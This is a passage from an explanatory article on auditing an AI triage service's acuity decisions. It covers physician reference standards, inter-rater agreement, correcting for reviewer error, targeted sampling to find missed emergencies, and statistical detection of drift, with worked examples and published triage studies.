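Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A physician who knows that the woman had a heart attack will see the ache between her shoulder blades as an obvious warning. If the file said that she had strained a muscle, the same ache would look harmless. Her answers to the AI are the same in either case, so the reference acuity should also be the same.

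Hindsight would also raise the measured error rate when more patients return to the clinic, because returning patients have often got worse and physicians would judge their cases more harshly.

The clinic can measure how knowing the outcome affects its reviewers by giving old cases to two groups of physicians, one with the outcomes and one without, and comparing the acuity levels they assign. In the monthly audit, nobody looks at the outcome until the reference acuity is final.

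### Two independent levels

Two physicians now read the woman's file separately. Both work from the same written definitions, because "urgent" means different things to different doctors. AcuityBench's instructions defined each level of urgency by the resources a patient needed as well as by time. A patient belonged at the emergency level if she needed an emergency department's tests, monitoring or immediate treatment, and at the 48-hour level if an outpatient clinic could do the work-up. Physicians could also choose a boundary label, such as "48 hours or emergency", when both levels were reasonable.

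Instructions can greatly affect how many errors a review confirms. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models check 1,295 possible errors in clinical notes that AI scribes had drafted from recorded consultations. With the same model and evidence, 9.3% were confirmed under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Physicians probably wouldn't change their answers that much, and the notes had nothing to do with acuity. Still, a clinic that rewrites its definitions in June can't safely compare its June error rate with May's.

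An emergency physician reads the woman's file, suspects a heart attack and chooses emergency care. A family doctor thinks gallstones are more likely and chooses 48 hours. Neither sees the other's answer.

### Settling disagreements

The clinic could ask the two physicians to discuss their disagreement. This helps when one of them has overlooked a line in the file, but one may just defer to a more senior or more stubborn colleague. Alternatively, a third physician can read the file without knowing the earlier answers, and the clinic can take the middle of the three levels. If she chooses emergency care, that becomes the reference acuity. When the three physicians choose three different levels, a discussion is worth the extra time.

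Averaging physicians' acuity ratings works less well. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two critical care clinicians score the output of two AI triage tools on a six-point quality scale. The team adjudicated the 21 of 1,040 ratings where the scores differed by three points or more, and averaged the others. Averaging is reasonable for a quality score, but the average of the acuity ratings "self-care" and "48 hours" is "within weeks", which neither physician thought was right.

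The clinic must finish adjudication before anyone looks at the AI's level. Kim and colleagues' study shows why. Sentinel, the AI, matched the clinicians' majority level in 69.4% of 467 readings. Two physicians then reviewed the 17 readings that the AI had rated at least two levels more urgent than the majority had. Each physician sided with the AI in about 90% of them, and after discussion they sided with it in all 17. They may well have been right, but a second review of only those readings can only remove errors from the AI's record. A fair second review would also include readings that the AI had rated less urgent than the majority had, and readings where everyone agreed.

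Once the reference acuity is fixed, staff compare it with the AI's level and record the woman's case as a missed emergency. The comparison is simple here because the AI chose one of four levels. Some chatbots only give advice in prose, such as "call your doctor, but go to the emergency department if the pain gets worse", and someone has to decide which level that amounts to. In AcuityBench, two authors assigned levels to the same chatbot answers and agreed on 73.3% of them.

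### How often physicians disagree

Linzmayer and colleagues report that 697 of their 914 cases (76%) reached consensus. However, 247 of those cases came with levels from earlier datasets, and the team did not have them rated again. For the other 667, five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 each chose a level without seeing the others' answers. They reached consensus on 450 (67%).

The team defined consensus generously. They squared the difference between each pair of physicians' levels and called a case ambiguous if the average of these squares was above 0.75. If three physicians choose "see a doctor within 48 hours" and two choose "emergency", the average is 0.6, so the case counts as consensus. Splits between two neighbouring levels can never exceed the limit, so in all 217 ambiguous cases at least two physicians were two or more levels apart, for instance at "monitor at home" and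 "see a doctor within 48 hours".

Physicians agreed far more in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). Fifty clinicians rated 112 written psychiatric cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. The researchers called a case clear if at least 75% of its ratings were at one level, and an edge case if at most one rating fell outside two neighbouring levels. Only two cases met neither condition. This rule allows one outlier, however extreme, while AcuityBench's rule does not. The cases were also computer-generated summaries written with the same four levels in mind, and real patients write less tidily. Of the AcuityBench cases taken from a public medical forum, 37% were ambiguous, and an online triage service should expect a rate closer to that.

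### Weighted kappa

Two physicians can agree often by luck, especially when most patients belong at the same few levels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose the clinic's two physicians choose the same level in 240 of the 300 cases (80%), are one level apart in 54 and two levels apart in six. Each physician put 31% of patients at self-care, 41% at "within weeks", 26% at 48 hours and 2% at emergency care. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree on 33% of cases, so kappa is 0.70.

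Plain kappa treats a one-level disagreement as no better than a three-level one. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. In the usual quadratic version, disagreements of one, two and three levels count as 1, 4 and 9:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared distance between the two physicians' levels, and $D_e$ is the average expected by chance. The observed average is (54 × 1 + 6 × 4) / 300 = 0.26. The chance average is 1.30, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.80.

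That result is little evidence of agreement on emergencies because they are so rare. If each physician marked six of the 300 patients as emergencies and only two patients were on both lists, they would agree on whether 97% of the patients were emergencies, but kappa would be only 0.32. The clinic should therefore report agreement on emergencies separately.

Kim and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.778 between Sentinel and the clinicians' majority. The kappa is high even though exact agreement was 69.4%, because 95.9% of the AI's levels were within one level of the majority. Linzmayer and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.545 over all 667 cases, 0.863 for the consensus cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones. The last two figures mostly reflect the sorting, since the team grouped the cases by agreement. A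 clinic that reviews every case it draws should compare its alpha with 0.545.

### Cases with no agreed level

Some cases have no single right answer, and the rule for scoring them can change the result more than the AI's performance does. For example, the physicians might find that six of the 300 patients were clearly under-triaged. In another 20 cases, they might consider two neighbouring levels defensible, with the AI having chosen the less urgent one in 12. The under-triage rate would be 2% if those 12 were scored as correct and 6% if they were scored as errors.

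| Rule for the 20 cases | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 of 280, or 2.1% |
| Accept either level | 6 of 300, or 2.0% |
| Require the more urgent level | 18 of 300, or 6.0% |

Linzmayer and colleagues left such cases out of their main accuracy figures, and Kim and colleagues left out 33 of 500 readings because the clinicians had tied. The psychiatric study accepted either level. Excluding cases is the worst choice for an audit, because patients are often at most risk in the unclear ones. Accepting either level is fairer to the AI, and the clinic can publish the stricter figure alongside the more lenient one. If one of the two levels is emergency care, the medical director should see the case whichever rule applies.

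### When the reviewers are wrong

Suppose the AI under-triages 2% of the 9,500 patients, and one physician reads every file. He catches 80% of the under-triaged patients but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Patients | Flagged as under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly under-triaged | 190 | 152 |
| Not under-triaged | 9,310 | 186 |
| Total | 9,500 | 338 |

The clinic would report an under-triage rate of 3.6%, nearly double the true one, and 55% of the flags would be false. The physician rarely flags a correctly handled patient, but there are 49 such patients for every under-triaged one, so the false flags outnumber the true ones. A bigger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around 3.6%.

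Even these assumptions may be optimistic. If two physicians disagree on a fifth of cases, each must be wrong in roughly a tenth. If half of those mistakes are non-urgent cases marked urgent, the physician wrongly flags about 5% of patients, the clinic reports a rate of 6.5%, and three quarters of the flags are false. The assumed 80% catch rate may also be too high. Kim and colleagues found that individual clinicians recognised only 60.0% of emergencies in a leave-one-out analysis, which compares each clinician with the rest of the panel.

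Extra readings help a lot if physicians make different mistakes. With the original figures of 80% and 2%, two readings plus a third for disagreements would lower the reported rate from 3.6% to 1.9%. But physicians have similar training and find the same cases confusing. If half of the false flags come from files that would mislead any physician, the reported rate would fall only to about 2.8%. No published study of live acuity audits seems to have measured how much of the error is shared.

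Epidemiologists have a formula for the remaining error, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

where $q$ is the reported rate, $s$ is the share of true errors that reviewers catch and $f$ is the share of correct cases that they wrongly flag. For the single physician, (3.56% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 2.0%, the true rate.

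The correction is very sensitive to $f$. If the clinic believed that $f$ was 1%, it would calculate a rate of 3.2%, and at 3% it would calculate 0.7%. If it used a value of $f$ above 3.56%, the calculated rate would be negative. A mistake about $s$ matters less, since using 60% instead of 80% gives 2.7%. The correction also widens the margin of error, here by about 28%, even if the clinic knows $s$ and $f$ exactly. When errors are this rare, preventing false flags with a third reading is usually better than subtracting them afterwards. The clinic should publish the uncorrected rate either way.

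### Testing reviewers with known cases

To estimate $s$ and $f$, the clinic can mix in cases whose correct level it already knows. These seeded cases look like all the others, go through the same two readings and adjudication, and do not count towards the AI's error rate.

To estimate a false-flag rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the clinic needs about 750 seeded cases in which the AI's level was correct. At 30 a month, that takes just over two years. Far fewer cases can still reveal a physician who sends nearly everyone to hospital.

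The answers also have to be beyond serious doubt. Fox and colleagues gave a physician 21 errors that their AI reviewers had confirmed, mixed with nine that the AI reviewers had rejected. The physician upheld 20 of the 21, but also judged all nine rejected ones to be real errors. An independent clinician then reviewed a smaller set and upheld all 12 confirmed errors and all four rejected ones. The team explains that its AI reviewers had been told to be strict and so rejected many real but minor errors. That is plausible, but it means the rejected cases could not show whether either clinician would reject a false finding.

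Cases on which five physicians agreed unanimously are a good source of known answers, but they are also the easy ones, so reviewers will do better on them than on ordinary work. The clinic can add harder cases that a larger panel has debated at length, and report results for easy and hard cases separately.

### Choosing and managing reviewers

Emergency physicians mostly see patients who turn out to be ill, while family doctors see many whose symptoms go away. Either kind of experience can shift the reference acuity. Linzmayer and colleagues list their all-emergency panel as a limitation of AcuityBench. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, two emergency physicians gave the better triage tool an average of 5.41 out of 6, compared with 5.75 from the critical care clinicians, and were stricter mainly on caution and user trust. The emergency physicians could see the earlier scores, so fully independent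 ratings might have differed more. A clinic whose online service handles everything from rashes to chest pain can assign one emergency physician and one family doctor to each case.

New reviewers should practise on perhaps 30 settled cases and discuss their mistakes before the levels they assign count in the audit. Training makes physicians' judgments more alike, but not necessarily correct. If the trainer believes that back pain is never an emergency, every reviewer may learn to miss heart attacks that cause back pain.

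Reviewers should have no financial tie to the vendor and no role in running the triage service. Much of the research doesn't meet this standard. Everyone who wrote the Sentinel study is affiliated with AnsibleHealth, and AcuityBench's 20 raters are among its authors, though they had no product to defend. Physicians from another hospital are more independent, but they may not know, for example, that the local clinic has no appointments on Fridays. The written definitions should cover such local details.

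The six reviewers should rotate through all 15 possible pairs, with each pair reviewing 20 of the 300 cases, so that someone who is consistently stricter than the other five will stand out. When reviewers leave, the clinic should replace them one or two at a time, because an entirely new panel could change the measured error rate even if the AI's performance stayed the same.

Physicians get tired, and they may read the fortieth file of an evening less carefully than the first. The clinic can limit sessions to about 90 minutes, or 15 files, and give each physician the files in a different random order. It can then check whether disagreements become more common late in a session. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the case, which rewards speed. Pay must not depend on how many errors a physician finds.

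### Hours and cost

If each reading takes six minutes, two readings of 300 cases take 60 hours a month. If a fifth of the cases need a third reading of ten minutes, adjudication adds ten hours. The 50 emergency referrals add about 12 hours and 30 seeded cases about seven, for a total of about 89. Six physicians would each spend roughly 15 hours a month on the review.

The six and ten minutes are assumptions, and the clinic should replace them with times from its own records after the first month. A chat with a healthy 25-year-old may take two minutes to read, while an emergency department file with years of history could take 20. The adjudication rate affects the total less. If physicians disagreed on 40% of the 300 cases instead of 20%, the review would take only ten more hours.

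At an assumed $150 an hour, 89 hours of review cost $13,350 a month, or about $1.34 for each of the service's 10,000 monthly encounters. This excludes staff time for preparing the files. Kim and colleagues put the median cost of one Sentinel decision at $0.34, so checking a similar system could cost about four times as much as running it. A network with 100,000 monthly encounters could use the same number of reviews and pay about $0.13 per encounter.

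Even on a tight budget, a clinic is usually better off with a smaller sample that gets two readings and adjudication. Using the same 60 hours for single readings of 600 cases would reduce the sampling error by almost a third, but it would leave all the false flags in place, so the estimate would be more precise but still biased.

### Physicians as the standard

In a viewpoint published in JAMA in August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. They are writing about who should provide care, but if they are right, physician review would also become a less reliable way to audit AI, because most disagreements between a very good AI and its reviewers would be the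 reviewers' mistakes.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises the evidence in a viewpoint co-written by Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The viewpoint also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human to an AI that already outperformed humans made the results worse. It acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Both Khoslas have a financial interest, since Neal runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. Assigning acuity is not among the five tasks on which the viewpoint says AI rivals or beats physicians.

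The Sentinel study is more relevant. In its leave-one-out analysis, the AI recognised 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for the individual clinicians. The company was testing its own product, and the clinicians had only the prepared summaries, but the result still weakens the case for using a single physician as the judge.

If an AI made no under-triage errors, a physician who wrongly flags 2% of cases would still report an under-triage rate of 2%, so the clinic could never show that the true rate was lower. The clinic could still see changes in the rate, but they would look smaller than they were. If the true rate fell from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall from 3.6% to 2.8%.

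In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the viewpoint with the profession's usual answer that physicians have to stay in the loop. That is a position on how patients should receive care, and it does not make physicians more accurate reviewers. The viewpoint's evidence on human-AI teams doesn't settle how accurately physicians review cases either, because those experiments studied people who see the AI's answer and may override a correct one. A blinded reviewer never sees that answer and cannot change what happens to the patient.

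The standard can come from a panel of physicians rather than from one. The same analysis that makes individual clinicians look poor uses other clinicians as its reference, so a panel can evaluate an AI that outperforms each of its members. In an offline study of treatment planning by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote the reference for 40 cases without seeing any AI output, and recorded where reasonable experts could differ. A clinic can't do that for 300 cases a month, but it could do it for the few that its regular reviewers can't settle.

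Panels can't reliably settle the hardest cases. Linzmayer and colleagues asked a physician to review 20 of the most ambiguous AcuityBench cases. The physician agreed with the panel's middle level in six cases and with the level chosen by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, in ten. The sample is too small to show that the model was better, but it does show that the panel's answers to such cases can't be treated as fact. Replacing a panel member with an AI wouldn't solve this. When the team tried it on the 217 ambiguous cases, the panel's level changed 32% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, and nobody could say whether the new level was more correct.

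The other reply is to ask what happened to the patients. The hospital physician Sumant Ranji argues for this in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his response to the viewpoint. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. His criticism also applies to acuity audits, because agreement with a panel measures process too. The woman's heart attack is much stronger evidence that she needed urgent care than the opinions of three physicians. But the clinic never heard about it, and someone there would have to go looking to find out.

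## Finding missed emergencies

The audit found the case of the woman with the aching back by luck. An encounter that ends in self-care has a one-in-40 chance of being included in the monthly sample, so physicians would never read most cases like hers. A clinic can use the random sample to estimate how often its AI is wrong, but to find the patients the AI has put in danger, it also has to look in other ways.

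### How often 300 reviews find nothing

Suppose the AI misses an emergency in 0.2% of the 9,500 encounters, or 19 a month. If every encounter has the same chance of selection, the chance that $n$ reviews include at least one missed emergency is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the missed-emergency rate. For 300 reviews the chance is 45%. In the other 55% of months the physicians find none, although 19 patients needed emergency care and the AI sent them elsewhere.

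Solving for $n$ gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The clinic needs 1,497 reviews, or about 1,390 after correcting for the sample being a large share of the 9,500. At the reading times and pay assumed earlier, 1,500 reviews would take 350 physician hours and cost $52,500 a month, five times as much as 300 reviews. If the physicians recognise only 80% of the missed emergencies they read, the clinic needs about 1,870 reviews.

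The clinic could instead keep reviewing 300 cases a month and have the same 95% chance of finding a missed emergency within five months. But a single missed emergency gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If reviewers find one in 300 cases, the Wilson interval is 0.06% to 1.9%, or roughly 6 to 180 patients a month.

### Which levels to search

The clinic is more likely to find missed emergencies if it draws more cases from the triage levels where they are most common. An offline test of a consumer chatbot suggests that they are most common at a level other than self-care, the obvious place to look.

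OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature in its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the text included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. The test produced 960 responses in total. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct triage levels, on almost the same four-level scale as the invented service.

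Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. On those, ChatGPT Health was wrong for 65% of non-urgent cases and 52% of emergencies, but only 7% of cases that could wait weeks and 23% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers suspect that the model is biased towards the middle levels, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in training data.

A model can do well on cases of middling urgency because it favors the middle answer. Linzmayer and colleagues found two models that made almost no errors on 24-to-48-hour cases, largely because they gave that answer to most cases. Not all models do poorly on emergencies, however. Across the 12 models they tested, the error rate on emergencies ranged from under 1% to 34%.

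#### Four vignettes

The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses. All 64 responses were to four vignettes about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood of a person short of insulin. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 cases.

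A reviewer in the study's published *Peer Review File* objected that the two conditions probably made the system look worse on emergencies than it was. The reviewer also pointed out that the variations mostly didn't change the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients.

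Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned how the test scored answers. The original prompt required one of four letters as an answer and forbade clarifying questions. They first ran the basic variant of each vignette through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the original prompt. They then rewrote it as a patient might put it and let the models answer in prose. The table shows the share of answers that fell below the emergency level.

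| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% |
| Asthma, with findings | 81% | 0% | 38% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% |

When the six models had to answer the rewritten messages with a single letter, the overall rate was 21%, compared with 50% in prose. Much of the difference came from conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the prose answers typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The AI judges scored the main recommendation, which they often took to be the 24-to-48-hour level. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, three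 of five models did better in prose, choosing emergency care every time, compared with at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which missed one of the four emergencies in its basic variants. Their result weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often people get dangerous advice, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. The physician who checked their scoring did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. An audit needs a written rule for scoring conditional advice. The clinic could score the main instruction and record separately whether the patient was able to check the condition.

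#### Later versions

According to NDTV, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* later reported progress with GPT-5.5 Instant on the company's own health evaluations. An outside test of ChatGPT-5.5 on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found under-triage in 4.7% of 150 responses and in four of the 50 high-risk ones. Those figures are much lower than 52%, but the test asked different questions and did not use the ChatGPT Health product. No published retest of that product seems to exist.

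#### Sampling the middle levels

All 33 of the missed emergencies went to the 24-to-48-hour level. An audit that read only self-care cases would have found none of them.

The invented clinic takes half of its sample from the 48-hour level. If all 19 of its missed emergencies are there, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one in a month, compared with 46% if it sampled all encounters at the same rate. If all 19 are in self-care, where the AI put the woman with the aching back, the chance is 38%. The clinic should therefore sample the 48-hour level heavily but keep sampling the others.

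The study also found a failure that comparing levels can't detect. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health gave the same acceptable level in all 32 responses. However, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Reviewers can catch this by recording their own level and then checking whether the patient saw a crisis message.

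### Using later events to pick cases

Even the 69% is only the chance of finding at least one of the 19. To find most of them, the clinic needs targeted review of cases with a trigger, which is an event that suggests the AI may have been wrong. The clinic could start by looking for these four triggers among patients the AI did not send to emergency care.

| Trigger | Window after the AI's advice |
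|---|---|
| Emergency visit or unplanned admission | 72 hours |
| Death from any cause | 30 days |
| Clinician raised the level to emergency care | Same encounter |
| Complaint or incident report about delayed care | Whenever it arrives |

The 72-hour window comes from emergency departments, which often review patients who return within three days. The windows are starting points for an invented service, and a real clinic should adjust them based on its own results.

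A longer follow-up window catches slower illnesses but also more unrelated visits. If one person in 1,000 goes to an emergency department on any given day for unrelated reasons, 9,500 patients will make about 29 such visits in three days and 285 in 30. For the first few months, the clinic could review visits up to seven days after the advice and note when patients with confirmed missed emergencies came in. If nearly all came in within two days, it can shorten the window.

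Suppose 60 of the 9,500 patients visit an emergency department within 72 hours, and physicians reviewing those 60 cases find 12 missed emergencies. That is one for every five reviews, compared with one for every 500 in an equal-chance sample. The extra reviews take about 14 hours a month. These yields are assumptions, and a clinic should publish its own for each trigger.

Nurse overrides arrive sooner than visits, often before any harm, but there are none when no nurse is on duty. Complaints are rare and arrive late. A patient who died at home can't file one, but a relative's complaint may describe something that no record contains.

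### Records from other hospitals

A different hospital system treated the woman's heart attack, so the clinic's records would not have triggered a review. Suppose only five of the 12 patients with missed emergencies went to the clinic's own hospital. To find the other seven, the clinic would have to link its list of encounters to outside records.

In the United States, a clinic can often learn of its patients' hospital admissions through a health information exchange, a network that hospitals use to share patient records. Some exchanges send an alert within hours of an admission. Insurance claims can cover hospitals outside the network but may take months to arrive, and death registries identify patients who died without reaching a hospital. The clinic needs legal authority to use each source, and it should give the reviewers only the information they need.

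Record linkage can fail without anyone noticing. If the health information exchange lists a patient under her maiden name, her visit won't appear and she will look like someone who recovered at home. The clinic should report how many patients it could not match and treat their outcomes as unknown. It could also phone a random sample of them to ask whether they sought care elsewhere. When a large hospital joins the exchange, the number of misses found will jump even if the AI has not changed.

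### Why the outcome can't decide the case

A patient's outcome does not prove whether the AI chose the right level of care. A 30-year-old who reported only a mild fever and a sore throat may be in intensive care with sepsis two days later, although self-care was reasonable advice for the symptoms she reported. A man with crushing chest pain whom the AI told to see a doctor within 48 hours may recover because he ignored the advice and went straight to hospital.

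The trigger therefore determines only which cases the physicians read. As with any other case, the file omits the outcome to prevent hindsight bias. Staff should also mix the triggered cases with the random ones, because a physician who knows that a batch came from emergency visits will expect errors.

### Combining targeted and random cases

If the clinic reviews the 60 patients with emergency visits along with 300 random cases, it might find 12 missed emergencies in 360 reviews, or 3.3%. That is about 17 times the true rate of 0.2%, because the clinic selected 60 of the patients for having had emergency visits.

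The clinic can still use both groups if it knows each encounter's chance of selection. It waits three days after each week ends, reviews everyone who made an emergency visit, and draws the 300 random cases from the other 9,440. The estimated number of missed emergencies is then

$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if reviewed case $i$ was a missed emergency and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. A missed emergency among the 60 counts as one patient, because the clinic was certain to review it. One among the random cases counts as about 31.

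Seven of the 19 patients with missed emergencies made no emergency visit that the clinic could find. In about 80% of months, the random cases include none of those seven, and the clinic estimates 12 missed emergencies. In most other months, the random cases include one of the seven, and the estimate is about 43. Over many months, the estimates average 19. The standard error is about 15 patients, compared with 22 if the clinic used all 360 reviews on an equal-chance sample.

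Suppose that in one month physicians find 12 missed emergencies among the triggered cases and none among the random ones. If they judged those cases correctly, 12 is the minimum number of missed emergencies. By the rule of three, there could still be as many as about 94 more among the other 9,440 patients. Targeted review may find some of them, but the clinic would have to review more random cases to lower that upper limit.

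The same weights magnify reviewers' mistakes. If the physicians wrongly call one random case a missed emergency, the estimate rises by 31 patients. A larger panel should reread the random cases flagged as missed emergencies, mixed with others that the first reviewers did not flag.

The clinic can add overrides and deaths to the group it always reviews, provided it closes that list before drawing the random cases. To include deaths, it has to wait 30 days before the draw. The clinic should still review a complaint that arrives after the draw, but it can't use that complaint to change the month's estimate.

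### Estimating the misses that nobody found

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. A biologist tags some of the fish in a lake, releases them, and later nets a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have tags, she infers that she tagged about a quarter of all the fish.

A clinic can treat two lists of confirmed missed emergencies in the same way. Suppose emergency visits identified 12, nurses' overrides identified eight, and five patients were on both lists. The estimated total is

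$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 8}{5} \approx 19$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. The two lists contain 15 different patients, so about four were on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a patient's chance of being on the other. Overrides and emergency visits don't meet that condition, because a nurse who spots an emergency tells the patient to go to hospital. If this advice raised the overlap from five to seven, the estimate would drop to about 14. The lists would then contain 13 patients, and the clinic would conclude that it had found nearly everyone when six were still missing. Severe symptoms cause a similar problem because they make both an override and a hospital visit more likely. The estimate also leaves out patients who had no chance of appearing on either list.

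Capture-recapture is most useful to a clinic that has two fairly unrelated lists and no random sample, and even then it will often underestimate the total. The invented clinic has a random sample, so it can add up its weighted monthly results instead. Over a year, it would expect to find about 144 missed emergencies through emergency visits and perhaps three among the 3,600 random cases. Each of those three represents 31 patients, so the estimated total is about 240, compared with a true figure of 228. The 95% interval runs from about 160 to 420.

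## Detecting drift

The vendor of the hypothetical triage service installed a new version of the AI on 1 March. Physicians found six under-triaged patients among the 300 random cases in January, eight in February and 11 in March. The new version may be worse, or the March sample may have included more under-triaged patients by chance.

The statistical tools for detecting drift come mostly from manufacturing and surgery. Researchers have tested them on clinical AI mainly in simulations and on old records. No published study seems to have tested them in a live audit of AI-assigned acuity.

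### Why the error rate changes

The most obvious cause of drift is a new model version, which may handle chest pain better and headaches worse than the last. Adding a few words to the prompt, the written instructions a language model receives with every case, can have the same effect. If the AI produces a risk score, changing the threshold for "emergency" reduces under-triage but increases over-triage, or the reverse.

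The patients can change while the software stays the same. If the clinic starts serving a nursing home, more of the AI's cases will be old people with vague symptoms. Flu cases rise in winter, and in an epidemic an ordinary cough may come from a disease that did not exist when the vendor trained the model.

New clinical guidelines change which recommendations are correct. If cardiologists decide that a certain kind of palpitation needs same-day care, an AI that still recommends an appointment within weeks starts under-triaging those patients immediately.

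Documentation matters because the AI can use only the information it receives. If the clinic moves to a record system that stores medication lists as scanned images, the AI may miss that a man who hit his head takes blood thinners. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives a similar example, in which new laboratory instruments shift the values the AI receives.

Dolin and colleagues sort changes in the data into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change. In label shift, the share of patients with each correct answer changes. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same inputs changes. A new model version fits none of these types, since the data can stay the same.

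How often clinical AI gets worse is unclear. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes decline as a risk. It cites a test in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields deteriorated, but cautions against treating that figure as the share of pathology tools that will. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization, and none maintained its validation performance. Decline was more strongly associated with changes in when and whether data arrived than with changes in the patients. The study excluded systems whose vendors or owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds, so it can't compare the effects of workflow changes with those of software updates.

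### A model that drifted during the pandemic

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used the records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, to reconstruct what monitoring would have shown for a model that predicted which patients would have nausea or vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, froze it, and started the reconstruction at mid-December 2019.

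The monitoring score started to climb in May 2020, but the alarm did not come until late that year, roughly half a year later. The researchers offer three explanations: the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm could not show which explanation was right.

Another version, which retrained itself after every ten patients, set off no alarm. But its monitoring began only in October 2020, after the apparent shift, so the lack of an alarm is little evidence of how it would have performed in May.

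### A control chart

A control chart plots the error rate each month, with a limit that the rate should rarely cross unless something has changed. The usual limit is three standard errors above the baseline. For a baseline of 2% and an equal-chance sample of 300, it is

$$0.02 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{300}} = 0.044$$

A month's error rate exceeds the 4.4% limit if physicians find 14 or more errors. If the true rate stays at 2%, that happens about once in 25 years, so the clinic can take it seriously.

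But the chart detects drift slowly. If the true rate doubles to 4%, physicians will find about 12 errors in an average month, and only about one month in three will reach the 14 needed for an alarm. The average wait for an alarm is just over three months, and there is a 10% chance that six months will pass without one. During each month of waiting, about 190 more patients are under-triaged than at the original rate. With 1,000 reviews a month, the limit would fall to 3.3%, and about 85% of months would cross it.

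The chart also can't signal an improvement, because three standard errors below 2% is less than zero.

Some charts add rules for patterns, such as nine points in a row on the same side of the average. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied such rules in a radiotherapy department, where AI outlines organs and bones on scans. The rules detected a shift in the outlines of the humerus, the upper arm bone, but no other shift that the researchers could link to a change in the data or to staff relying too much on the AI. The study is closer to live auditing than a simulation, though an outline on a scan is much easier to measure than acuity.

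### A CUSUM

The control chart covers each month separately, so the 11 errors in March don't count towards April. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score across months. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes CUSUM as a common way to monitor surgeons' results.

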